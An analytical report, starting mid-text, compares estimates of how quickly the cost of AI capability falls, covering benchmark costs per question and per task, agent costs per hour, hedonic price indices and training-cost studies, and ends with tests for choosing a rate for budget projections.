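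On the same test, the cost of a correct answer fell much less than the cost of a fixed score. Among questions that models answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July 2026, the median cost of such an answer fell from 5.2 to 3.9 cents, because cheaper models had become able to answer correctly. Within each question, the cost of a full-credit answer rose, because answers got longer faster than tokens got cheaper. To get the saving, a buyer has to look for the cheapest model that is good enough, since the newest models tend to cost more on questions that older ones could already answer.

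### Why Epoch's rate is higher

The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures. In both, costs fell fastest in mathematics, and the MIT study's interval for AIME, 5.3 to 25.9, includes all of Epoch's rates. Its interval for GPQA has an upper end of 11.5, just below Epoch's average of 13 for all five exams. The studies are only partly independent, because the MIT study used Epoch AI's test results to count tokens.

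The most visible difference between the two estimates is the period they cover. The MIT data end in November 2025, before the sharp drop in FrontierMath costs and the 80% cut to Luna's price, which both came in mid-2026 and raise Epoch's rate. A measurement from that summer in CatalystNeuro's company blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* also suggests a faster fall. Using Artificial Analysis's cost per task, the post found that a given level of capability had become about 30 times cheaper in a year, with the decline speeding up. It would be risky to project forward a rate that depends so much on one summer's price cuts.

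The methods also differ. Epoch follows the cheapest way to reach each score, so its rate reflects only new record lows in price. The MIT team fits one rate to all the Pareto models on an exam, including expensive ones that qualify because of their high scores. When the team instead followed the cheapest models within a band of scores, as Epoch does, they found yearly falls ranging from 1.7- to 31-fold. An average of such different rates depends heavily on which scores it includes, and a study with many recently reached scores will report a faster fall than one with many scores reached long ago.

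Leaked exam questions could affect either result, and Zhu found that excluding suspect exams substantially changes a price index. So neither the 13-fold nor the 5- to 10-fold rate is a safe estimate for work very different from an exam.

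## The cost of completing coding, puzzle and research-mathematics tasks

On longer tasks, a model plans, runs tools, reads the results and retries when something fails, and the customer pays for every step. There is less evidence on these tasks than on exam questions, and much of it comes from tests only somewhat longer than an exam.

### FrontierMath in dollars

At OpenAI's list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2, the two FrontierMath runs described earlier, both with a score of about 27%, cost:

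April 2025: 43 × $4.40 = $189

December 2025: 5 × $14 = $70

The bill fell 2.7-fold in eight months, or about 4.4-fold a year. That is just below the 5- to 10-fold range that Epoch AI considers typical. (Input tokens would add a little to both bills.)

The models also ran at different reasoning efforts, high for o4-mini and low for GPT-5.2, so the saving came from replacing a small model that reasoned at length with a stronger one that reasoned briefly. A buyer who switched to GPT-5.2 at high effort would probably have got a better score but saved little or nothing.

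### ARC-AGI and a starting price that nobody paid

The cost of solving ARC-AGI puzzles has fallen much more steeply. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and about five minutes for one in the second.

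The usual starting point is a preview of OpenAI's o3 from December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI later sold a different version as o3, so the preview never had a price, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, estimated its cost from the prices of other models. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, lists the six-sample run at $200 a puzzle, based on the price of o1-pro. In December 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which lowered its estimate for the same run to $27 a puzzle.

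| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 (earlier $200) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The Gemini result comes from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and the last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). Between the six-sample run and DeepSeek's model, the cost fell about 88-fold a year if the run cost $27, or about 300-fold a year if it cost $200. Between the 1,024-sample run and DeepSeek's model, the cost fell 228,000-fold in 19 months, or about 2,100-fold a year.

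The preview used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs. At DeepSeek's listed output price of $0.28 per million tokens, two cents buys about 70,000 tokens, slightly more than one such sample. Nearly all of the fall in cost therefore comes from no longer answering each puzzle 1,024 times and from paying $0.28 per million tokens instead of an assumed $80.

A safer comparison starts with Gemini 3 Pro, which customers could buy, and ends with DeepSeek's model, which scored much higher. The cost fell 25-fold in just over eight months, or roughly 100-fold a year. Even this rate is imprecise, because a cost that rounds to two cents could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 cents, which puts the annual fall between 70- and 150-fold.

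*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set, at $1.90 a puzzle in December 2025. Less than eight months later, DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% at $0.04 a puzzle, a 47-fold fall in cost. Human testers had received $5 a puzzle plus a fee for showing up.

The cost did not fall steadily. The released version of o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50 a puzzle, and The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 scored 65.7% at $0.51 in August 2025. Switching to the newer model therefore did not lower the cost of scoring 60%.

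It's also unclear how far these savings extend beyond the puzzles. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of new forms of benchmark contamination. Training a model on similar puzzles can shorten its answers to them, and so lower their cost, without making other work cheaper. The first set also leaves little room for improvement, since the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5% on it in ARC Prize's *Results*.

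### Coding tasks: three fits to the same data

A 2025 analysis found that the cost of a given score on WeirdML halved roughly every two months, with similar results on Aider Polyglot. WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. A model writes a program, gets the program's results and revises it, with five calls per task. Aider Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in six languages.

The method resembles Epoch AI's for exams, with scores in steps of five percentage points, except that the analysis divides each month's cost by the cost when a model first reached the score. It then fits a line to the base-2 logarithm of all these relative costs. The slope depends on whether the fit treats the scatter around the line as error in the costs, in the dates or in both:

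| Scatter treated as error in | WeirdML halving time | Annual factor | Aider halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2.37 months | 33× | 2.43 months | 31× |
| Both | 1.99 months | 65× | 1.41 months | 365× |
| Date | 1.67 months | 146× | 1.03 months | about 3,200× |

Halving times of one to two and a half months correspond to a hundredfold range in the factor by which cost falls each year. The more scattered the data, the larger the gap between the first and last rows. The last halving time divided by the first is the share of the variation that the date accounts for, which is about 70% on WeirdML and 42% on Aider, whose data cover only about a year.

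The analysis takes its headline figure from the middle fit. The first row is better for projection, because a planner knows the date and wants to predict the cost. It is also the row where the two benchmarks agree, at slightly over 30-fold a year.

All three fits share a flaw in the data, because the WeirdML costs use prices from summer 2025 even for models released much earlier. This matters little for closed models, which usually keep their launch price, but companies that host open-weight models often cut theirs. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task in June 2023, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B matched it for $0.0014, about 430 times less. The cost fell 57-fold a year if that lower price dates from Llama's release in December 2024, but 21-fold a year if it dates from June 2025, when most of the tests took place. The distortion should be smaller across the whole data set, where open-weight models matter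 mainly from 2025 onwards.

Each series also starts when a model first reaches a score, and on exams that is when costs fall fastest. The scores aren't independent, because one cheap new model can lower the cost of reaching several of them at once.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR's tests include much longer tasks. The organisation times human engineers on software tasks and gives each model a time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take an engineer two hours. Horizons have grown exponentially, but they measure only what models can do, regardless of cost.

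Toby Ord suspects that much of the growth comes from higher spending. According to the summary of his view in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using more compute each time someone runs a model.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart of time horizon against spending to calculate what AI agents cost per hour of work. The hours are those a human would need, and METR's engineers cost about $120 an hour. At its most economical point, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. But returns diminish as a model approaches its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, or $10 per task, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or $240 per task. The longer tasks cost nearly 25 times as much, though they were less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an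 hour and failed half the time.

Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs and calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He warns against relying on the comparison with human wages, because METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the prices of o1, which was unusually expensive.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, who made Epoch AI's estimate of a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall, replied that a cost can recur with every use and still shrink quickly. He also thinks developers will get more from reinforcement learning than Ord's figures suggest. In one small-scale experiment, a better training method more than doubled the gain from each increase in compute.

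If Denain's rate holds for agents, even o3's $350 an hour would fall below the $120 human rate in six to eight months. Ord accepts that costs fall after a wait, so he and Denain disagree more about how much the wait matters than about the cost of old tasks.

The larger uncertainty is whether the rate holds for agents, and Denain gives several reasons to doubt it. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well they are distilled from larger ones. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and their benchmark scores tend to overstate their ability.

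### Progress under a spending cap

A 2026 analysis of METR's data disputes Ord's finding. For individual runs in which a model succeeded on a task close to its time horizon, it divided the cost of the run by what a human would have cost. The typical ratio was about 3%, or $3.60 for each hour a human would have needed, at a wage of $120 an hour. The ratio showed no upward trend as models improved.

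The disagreement arises mainly because Ord divides the budget in METR's chart by the model's measured horizon. That budget is a limit for each task, and it must be high enough to cover tasks much longer than the horizon, because the measured horizon also depends on the model's successes with those. In effect, Ord's method divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while reaching a horizon in that range on METR's chart takes a limit of more than $10 a task. Across models, the analysis estimates that Ord's method overstates the cost 9- to 64-fold.

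It then asks how quickly horizons would have grown if companies had refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. A task length counts as affordable if

chance of success × chance that a successful run stays under the cap ≥ 50%

If a model completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 80% of those successes stay under the cost cap, it completes 56% of one-hour tasks within the cap, so tasks of that length qualify. Two-hour tasks don't qualify if it completes 55% of them and 85% of those successes stay under the cap, because the combined rate is only 47%.

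Since 2024 the affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending is capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost, or not capped at all. A tight cap shortens the horizon somewhat but barely slows its growth, which is good evidence that METR's trend doesn't depend on rising spending.

The analysis of METR's data is weaker evidence on absolute cost. Models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, and including failed runs raises the ratio considerably for o1 and o3. The dollar figures are also approximate because METR's data give only total tokens, which the analysis prices at the average of the input and output rates.

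The analysis also does not show by what factor the cost of completing a fixed task falls each year. Tracking the same tasks over time would require tasks that the older models could also complete, and those take a human only about five minutes.

### Retries, checking and the software around the model

The cost of a finished job includes the failed attempts. *Agent economics* describes a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. In its example, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. A success then takes an average of 2, 4 and 16 attempts, respectively.

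Suppose such an agent costs $3 per hour of human-equivalent work, and a person paid $120 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt:

| Task length | Attempts per success | Model | Checking | Total | Human doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | $6 | $40 | $46 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 4 | $24 | $80 | $104 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 16 | $192 | $320 | $512 | $480 |

If the model becomes 10 times cheaper, the four-hour task still costs $339, only a third less. If it instead becomes reliable enough to complete half of all two-hour tasks, the four-hour task needs four attempts and costs $128. A better model at the same price can therefore save more than a cheaper one. (The example assumes that attempts are independent, whereas a model that fails a task once is often likely to fail it again.)

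Assuming a constant failure rate may be too pessimistic. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* also tries a version in which costs rise more gently with task length, though still faster than human costs. It argues, from a theoretical model and without measured costs, that human checking is a larger part of the cost of complex tasks than computing is. Checking is cheap where a program can test the answer, as on all the benchmarks above, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of work that a person has to read.

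The software around the model, called the harness, can change the cost as much as a new model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the third puzzle set, a set of small games with no instructions. The model scored 62.7% for $26,098 with a standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% for $18,817 with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the same two features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

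More reasoning also made the games cheaper. With the standard harness and no reasoning, Astra scored 35.2% and cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as at maximum effort. A model that can't work out how a game works probably makes many useless moves, and each move adds the cost of another call. On exam questions, by contrast, extra reasoning usually raises the cost.

Even the better run was expensive compared with paying people. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed, so $18,817 would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games.

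No published series seems to track the cost of accepted work in ordinary use. Such a series would have to follow the same kind of job for years and count every attempt, the reviewer's time and later corrections. Artificial Analysis's cost per task comes closest among the regular measures, but it covers benchmark tasks. *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (Artificial Analysis, July 2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost.

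Cost per task reflects discounts on repeated text, which a token price list can hide. An agent sends much of the same text again at every step, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Joos (2026), in *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that DeepSeek's model came within a point of Luna at about 60% less per task, largely because DeepSeek's discount is 98% rather than the usual 90%. At equal list prices, repeated text would cost a DeepSeek customer a fifth as much as it would with the usual discount.

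## A price index built as a statistical office would build it: about 40% a year

Statistical offices track the average price change across a whole market, so they can tell whether customers spent more because they bought more or because prices rose. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, built this kind of index for text and code models sold through APIs. It uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, dated February 2024 to August 2026. Nearly all the prices come from Internet Archive copies of web pages, and 13,829 of the prices appeared only in the pages' underlying code.

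### A new model has no old price

The standard method is a matched-model index. For every product on sale in two consecutive months, the statistician divides the new price by the old one, then averages these ratios. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software this way in its consumer price index, without using a regression to adjust for quality.

A product has no earlier price in the month it launches, so it joins the average a month later. Its advantage over older products never enters the index at all. Zhu illustrates this with three imaginary models, each twice as capable as the last and launched at a similar price. With invented prices per million tokens:

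| | Model A (capability 1) | Model B (capability 2) | Model C (capability 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | | |
| After 1 year | $9.80 | $9.90 | |
| After 2 years | $9.60 | $9.70 | $9.80 |

The index tracks A in the first year and both A and B in the second. Each price falls about 2% a year, so the index falls about 4% in two years. A buyer who started with A and switched to C paid 2% less for four times the capability, or about 75% less per unit.

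Zhu cites research that found the same problem with microprocessors. An official matched-model index understated the fall in their prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips.

### The hedonic regression

A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for quality, then removes that part from the price change. It needs a measure of quality, and Zhu estimates a capability score θ for each model by fitting

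ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a × (θ − d) + error

to 4,605 results for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with results for both older and newer models serve as anchors. They go into the fit first, and all other benchmarks and models take their places relative to them. The resulting ranking is close to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a correlation of 0.93 across 504 models.

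The price regression is

ln(price) = α + β × θ + δₜ + error

The coefficient β measures how much more a better model costs than a worse one in the same month. The month effect δₜ is the price level that remains after allowing for capability. If δ drops by 0.05 between two months, a model of any given capability has become about 5% cheaper. Zhu fits the equation to 13 months of prices, keeps the change in δ between the last two months, then moves the window forward by a month and repeats. This allows β to change between windows. The premium for a better model shrank, with β falling from 0.80 in the first window to 0.44 in the last.

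Each change in δ splits exactly into two parts:

change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year, while average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. With a typical β of 0.56, a model one standard deviation better cost 75% more, so the capability gain alone would have raised the log price by about 0.55 a year (0.56 × 1.46 ÷ 1.5). Using the β from each month's own window instead gives 0.58. The log of the index therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, a fall of about 40%.

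The 95% interval for the yearly fall runs from 10% to 59%. The matched-model index, which tracks the prices of individual models, fell by only 7%. The average price still rose because the mix of models on sale changed. Most of the quality-adjusted fall came from better models going on sale.

A regression can value capability only by the extra amount that better models cost. The three imaginary models all cost nearly the same, so β would be close to zero and the hedonic index would fall just 4%, like the matched-model index. In the real market, better models cost more, but obsolete models that stay listed at their old prices lower β, so the hedonic index may still miss part of the price decline.

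### Most of the fall came in three months of 2025

The index dropped in steps, when particular models entered the data:

| Month | Fall in the index | Largest contributions to the step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 14% | DeepSeek-R1 (34%), o3-mini (13%) |
| May 2025 | 10% | GPT-4.1 nano (66%), GPT-4.1 mini (33%) |
| September 2025 | 21% | GPT-5 nano (43%), GPT-5 mini (21%) |

These three months account for 63% of the total change. Listings already on sale moved the log index by no more than 0.002 in any of them. The February step is the least certain, because eight of its fifteen entrants were older models that the archive hadn't captured before. Starting the index a month later, which leaves out that step, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

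The index fell 56% between January and December 2025. By July 2026 it had risen about 5% from its December level, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. Two versions of the index that start in 2024 show slower declines of 0.23 to 0.31 a year, and their intervals include zero change.

An earlier version of the paper included August 2026 and reported 0.73 a year. August was the only month with prices from live web pages, and 286 of July's 295 listings disappeared from the data when the source changed. Among the 203 models with prices in both months, the median change was zero. Zhu dropped August after seeing the result, which broke a rule set beforehand, but the change of source is a sound reason to exclude it, and the paper reports both figures.

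### Errors in the capability scores

Benchmarks give only an estimate of capability, and the estimate is rough for models that few people have tested. Zhu compared three ways of handling the error in these estimates.

The method chosen in advance draws 20 possible scores for each model, from the range its benchmark results allow, and calculates the index for each draw. Random errors in capability flatten the slope of price against capability, β. With the draws, β is 61% of its value without them, so the method tends to underestimate how fast the price falls.

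Using each model's best estimate as if it were exact gives the fastest fall, 0.89 a year. The third method, regression calibration, moves the least certain scores towards the average for models that entered in the same month, and gives 0.75. The table also shows the results without six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked:

| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | 95% interval | Without six suspect anchors | 95% interval |
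|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.51 (40% a year) | 0.11 to 0.89 | 0.34 (29%) | −0.17 to 0.79 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (53%) | 0.43 to 1.07 | 0.35 (30%) | −0.001 to 0.71 |
| Best estimate as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.59 to 1.19 | 0.38 (32%) | 0.04 to 0.72 |

A negative bound means a price rise. Zhu does not know which treatment is right, so the range of 0.34 to 0.89 (annual factors of 1.4 to 2.4) is a fairer summary than 0.51 alone.

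### What leaked exam questions do to a price trend

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model then scores higher than it would on new questions. Suppose a study tracks the price of the cheapest model that scores at least 50%, and a very cheap new model would score 46% on unseen questions. If leaked questions raise its score to 51%, the study uses its price and reports a sharp fall in the cost of an ability the model doesn't have.

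Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten anchors. Scores on a sound exam should relate to overall capability in the same way for older and newer models. Zhu could check this for nine of the anchors, and six failed: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the AI2 science exam ARC (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). Several of the steepest published price declines rely on GPQA Diamond, and the popular 10-fold rule relies on MMLU.

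This evidence is indirect, because newer models differ from older ones in more than their exposure to the exams. Comparing models released before and after an exam's publication would be more direct, but only three of the ten anchors allow it, because the other seven are older than nearly every model in the data. Those three, WeirdML, a mock AIME and METR's time horizons, all showed a mismatch. They stay in the reduced set because the exclusion list follows the indirect test, so the lower rates don't come from clean benchmarks either.

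Removing the six suspects hardly changes the ranking of 496 models (the rank correlation is 0.998). The estimated fall shrinks by 0.40 a year under regression calibration and by 0.51 with the best estimates. With random draws it shrinks by 0.17, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

The ranking of models can stay the same while the distances between them change. Suppose three models with capability 1, 2 and 3 cost $1, $2 and $4, so each extra point doubles the price. A new model with capability 4 is released at $4. At that rate it would cost $8, so buyers get it for 50% less.

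Now suppose a different set of exams puts the old models at 1, 3 and 5 and the new one at 6. The order is the same, and the new model is still one point ahead of the best old one. But the price now doubles every two points, so the new model should cost $5.66, and at $4 it is only 29% cheaper.

Much the same happened in the data. With the best estimates, removing the six exams barely changed the average gain in capability, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, but it cut the typical β from 1.00 to 0.48, so the same progress was worth about half as much.

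Part of the slower fall may come from measuring a different mix of abilities, rather than from leaks. The exclusion also removes the anchors for science, general knowledge and common sense, and the four that remain test competition mathematics, machine-learning programming and software work.

### Why this is so far below 13-fold a year

Roodman's estimate is that the cost falls 13-fold a year, which in log terms is five times as fast as the hedonic index (2.56 against 0.51). Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu averages over the whole price list. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, the cost of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond probably fell about 5-fold. The same cut to one of the 295 listings in July's data would lower the geometric average price by about half a percent.

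The difference in what they track explains less than half of the gap, judging by Zhu's estimates for the cheapest models. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 0.46 natural log units a year, or 37%. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84, or 57%, though the estimate ranged from 0.22 to 1.45 depending on the draw of capability scores. The total gap is 2.05, and switching to the cheapest models closes about 0.33 of it at the 75th-percentile threshold, or 0.94 at the top of the range.

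Some of the remaining difference comes from the unit. A price per token misses the savings from shorter answers, which contributed a lot to the lowest costs per exam question.

The periods also differ. The hedonic index covers 18 months, starting after most of the steep price falls of 2023 and 2024 and ending as Luna's price cut took effect. Both capability bars were set at levels that models had already reached by January 2025, and older levels get cheaper more slowly.

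The hedonic index also has no sales data, so it gives an unused listing the same weight as a bestseller. Zhu checked the effect of weighting on 56 models with 2025 usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers. A simpler hedonic index for those models fell 7-fold a year without weights and about 22-fold a year when weighted by tokens used. The sample is small and unusual, but it suggests that customers moved towards better-value models, so the average token may have become cheaper much faster than the average listing.

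List prices also leave out negotiated discounts and savings on repeated text. Customers' actual costs fell faster than the index if these discounts grew over the period, and more slowly if they shrank.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the results can't confirm or refute the 13-fold rate. Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, and the series applies those counts to every earlier month. The series covers just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data. Three versions of the per-task index give yearly log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and all three intervals include zero.

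### Two other quality-adjusted indices

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, doubt that hedonic methods suit AI, because these methods need stable product features and AI often improves in jumps. Their preliminary index divides a leading model's launch price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across 19 launches from March 2023 to March 2026, this adjusted price fell 38.5% a year, with a 95% interval of 14% to 56%. The unadjusted price fell 24.5% a year.

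The agreement with the 40% figure may be a coincidence. The zero point of the capability scale is arbitrary, so a ratio of two scores has no fixed meaning. A rise from 120 to 156 is 30%, but if 70 is subtracted from every score, the same rise is from 50 to 86, or 72%. The growth rates that Bontadini and colleagues cite imply a gain of roughly 30% over the three years, which would make the adjusted fall only about 31% a year. Their calculation seems to use the scores in some other way. A hedonic regression doesn't depend on the zero point, because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the change in δ.

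The OECD has a broader index that also covers image and audio models. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reported that this index had fallen about 80% in two years. Zhu dates the fall to the 22 months between March 2023 and January 2025, which makes it 58% a year, or 0.88 in logs. This is near the top of the 0.34 to 0.89 range, but the OECD figure covers an earlier period and a wider group of products.

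For language models, the OECD measures quality as a weighted sum of benchmark scores. This raises the same doubts as the hedonic index, because leaked questions can distort the sum and the choice of weights determines the measured quality gaps between models. André and colleagues found that each month, cheaper or better models replaced 30% of those with the best combinations of price and performance, which matches the role of new entrants in the hedonic index.

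A 2026 update, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, covers only language models. Their quality-adjusted price fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51% a year, while the number of models on sale rose from 22 to 453. The OECD warns that falling prices may not lower the cost of using AI, because agents use far more tokens for each task.

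## Why the rates differ, and which ones can go into a cost projection

Zhu's estimate of a 40% fall per year and Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold fall per year are for the same market, in partly the same months, and both can be right. A planner still has to pick one, and the choice changes a serving bill projected two years ahead by a factor of about 60.

The table lists the main rates, each with the budget line it most closely matches. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while others show how much the rate changes with another reasonable choice of model, exam or dates.

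| Rate | Held fixed | Cost counted | Period | Annual factor | Range | Budget line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining GPT-2 | CORE score | Chip rent, final run | 2019–2026 | 2.5× | 2.0–2.7 | Final run, small model |
| AlexNet studies | Image accuracy | Operations | 2012–2022 | 1.7× and 2.5× | 1.4–8 for the second | None for language models |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss | Operations | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3 (preprint), 1.5–64 (conference) | Final run, before chip gains |
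| Patel and Han | Average of ten exams | Operations, small runs | 2019–2025 | 1.9× | Single estimate | Final run, before chip gains |
| Amodei | Not specified | Training cost | Guess in 2025 | 4× | Single estimate | Final run |
| GPT-4-level final runs | Various exam scores | Chip rent | 2023–2026 | 2.2–4.6× | 1.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | Final run |
| GPT-4 to Trinity Large | MMLU score | Whole programme | 2023–2026 | 2.0–2.2× | One pair | Whole training programme |
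| Scher | Composite score | Operations | 2023–2025 | 16× median, 57× mean | 2–200 (forecast) | A follower's final run, before chip gains |
| *Rosetta Stone* study | Composite score | Operations | Up to 2025 | 6× | 1–50 | Final run, before chip gains |
| Epoch AI's review of such studies | General capability | Operations | Up to 2025 | 10× | 2–50 | Final run, before chip gains |
| Epoch AI, chip sales | Arithmetic | Purchase price | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66 | Chip purchases |
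| H100 contracts | Arithmetic | One-year rent | 2023 to April 2026 | 1.08× | Rent rose 41% in the last six months | Chip rental |
| Tokens at GPT-4's level | MMLU score | Price per token | 2023–2026 | 4.5× | 17 until early 2025, then flat | API bill, short answers |
| Appenzeller; AI Index | MMLU score | Price per token | 2021–2024 | 10× and 21× | 4.8 for the first, counted from 2020 | API bill, short answers |
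| Epoch AI, 2025 | Scores on six benchmarks | Price per token | 2022–2025 | 50× median | 9–900 | API bill, short answers |
| Roodman and Bye | Scores on five exams | Cost per question | 2023–2026 | 13× | 7–19 by exam; 75 for new levels, 4.7 for old | API bill |
| *The Price of Progress* | Scores on three exams | Cost per exam | 2024–2025 | 5–10× | 2.4–11.5 on GPQA Diamond | API bill |
| FrontierMath pair | Score of 27% | Output tokens | April–December 2025 | 4.4× | One pair | API bill, hard mathematics |
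| Coding tests | Test score | Cost per task | 2023–2025 | 31–33× | Up to 3,200 with another fit | API bill, coding |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Score of 75% | Cost per puzzle | November 2025 to July 2026 | 100× | 70–150 | None |
| Du | Price class | Input price | 2020–2026 | 1.2–1.9× | Poor fit | None |
| Zhu, hedonic | Estimated capability | List price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.67× | 1.1–2.4 | API bill spread over many models |
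| Zhu, matched-model | The same model | List price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07× | | API bill tied to one model |
| OECD; Bontadini and colleagues | Weighted exam scores | List price | 2023–2026 | 1.6–2.4× | 1.2–2.3 for the second | API bill spread over many models |

### Where the spread comes from

Developers can make a given score cheaper to reach without lowering the pretraining loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but reinforcement learning comes later. According to Epoch AI, the leading model has gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since the first reasoning models appeared, while models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. This is one reason studies of a fixed loss find that training compute falls about 3-fold a year, while studies of a composite score find 6-fold or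 more. The cost of a completed task falls more slowly than the cost of the model, because it includes human checks, which don't get cheaper when the model does.

Prices also include a margin, and a reduction in that margin may account for part of the 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna's price. Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing can put list prices far from cost. Customers need to consider this when projecting their bills, since a provider can end a subsidy. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips shouldn't use an API price trend to project its costs.

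Tracking the cheapest model shows a faster fall in price than averaging over the market, partly because the number of qualifying models has grown. At the lower of Zhu's two capability thresholds, 14 models qualified in January 2025 and 268 in July 2026. The lowest of 268 prices will usually be below the lowest of 14, even if no seller has become more efficient. Buyers benefit from having more sellers, but the benefit is hard to repeat, because another increase of the same proportion would take more than 5,000 models.

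The age of the level matters about as much. New levels get cheaper much faster than old ones, so a study's average rate depends on how many new levels it includes.

For training, the rate also depends on which company is training the model. Epoch AI describes three ways for a company with less compute to keep up with the leaders: find better algorithms and data faster than they do, copy their innovations, or train on the output of their models. A leading company can't use the last two to reach a level of capability that nobody else has reached, so Scher's 16-fold median is a poor guide to the cost of its next model.

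### Tests for a usable figure

A rate should pass five tests before it goes into a projection:

1. It measures the cost that the budget will pay. A count of operations leaves out what they cost, and a token price leaves out how many tokens a task needs.
2. Its period is recent and long enough. A reasonable minimum is a period about as long as the projection, ending within the last year or so.
3. It has an interval, or at least a range across sensible alternatives.
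4. No other factor in the projection already contains part of it.
5. Somebody has already reached the level.

The fourth test is the easiest to fail by accident. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold fall in the cost of a GPT-2-level model consists of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from better data. These numbers are rough, but a forecaster who multiplies the 600-fold total by a separate rate for cheaper chips counts the hardware gain twice.

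#### Usable with a range

The estimates from retraining GPT-2 and from GPT-4-level runs both measure the cost of a final training run in money and cover several years. Together they suggest that this cost falls by a factor of about 2 to 4.6 a year, though neither estimate has a statistical interval.

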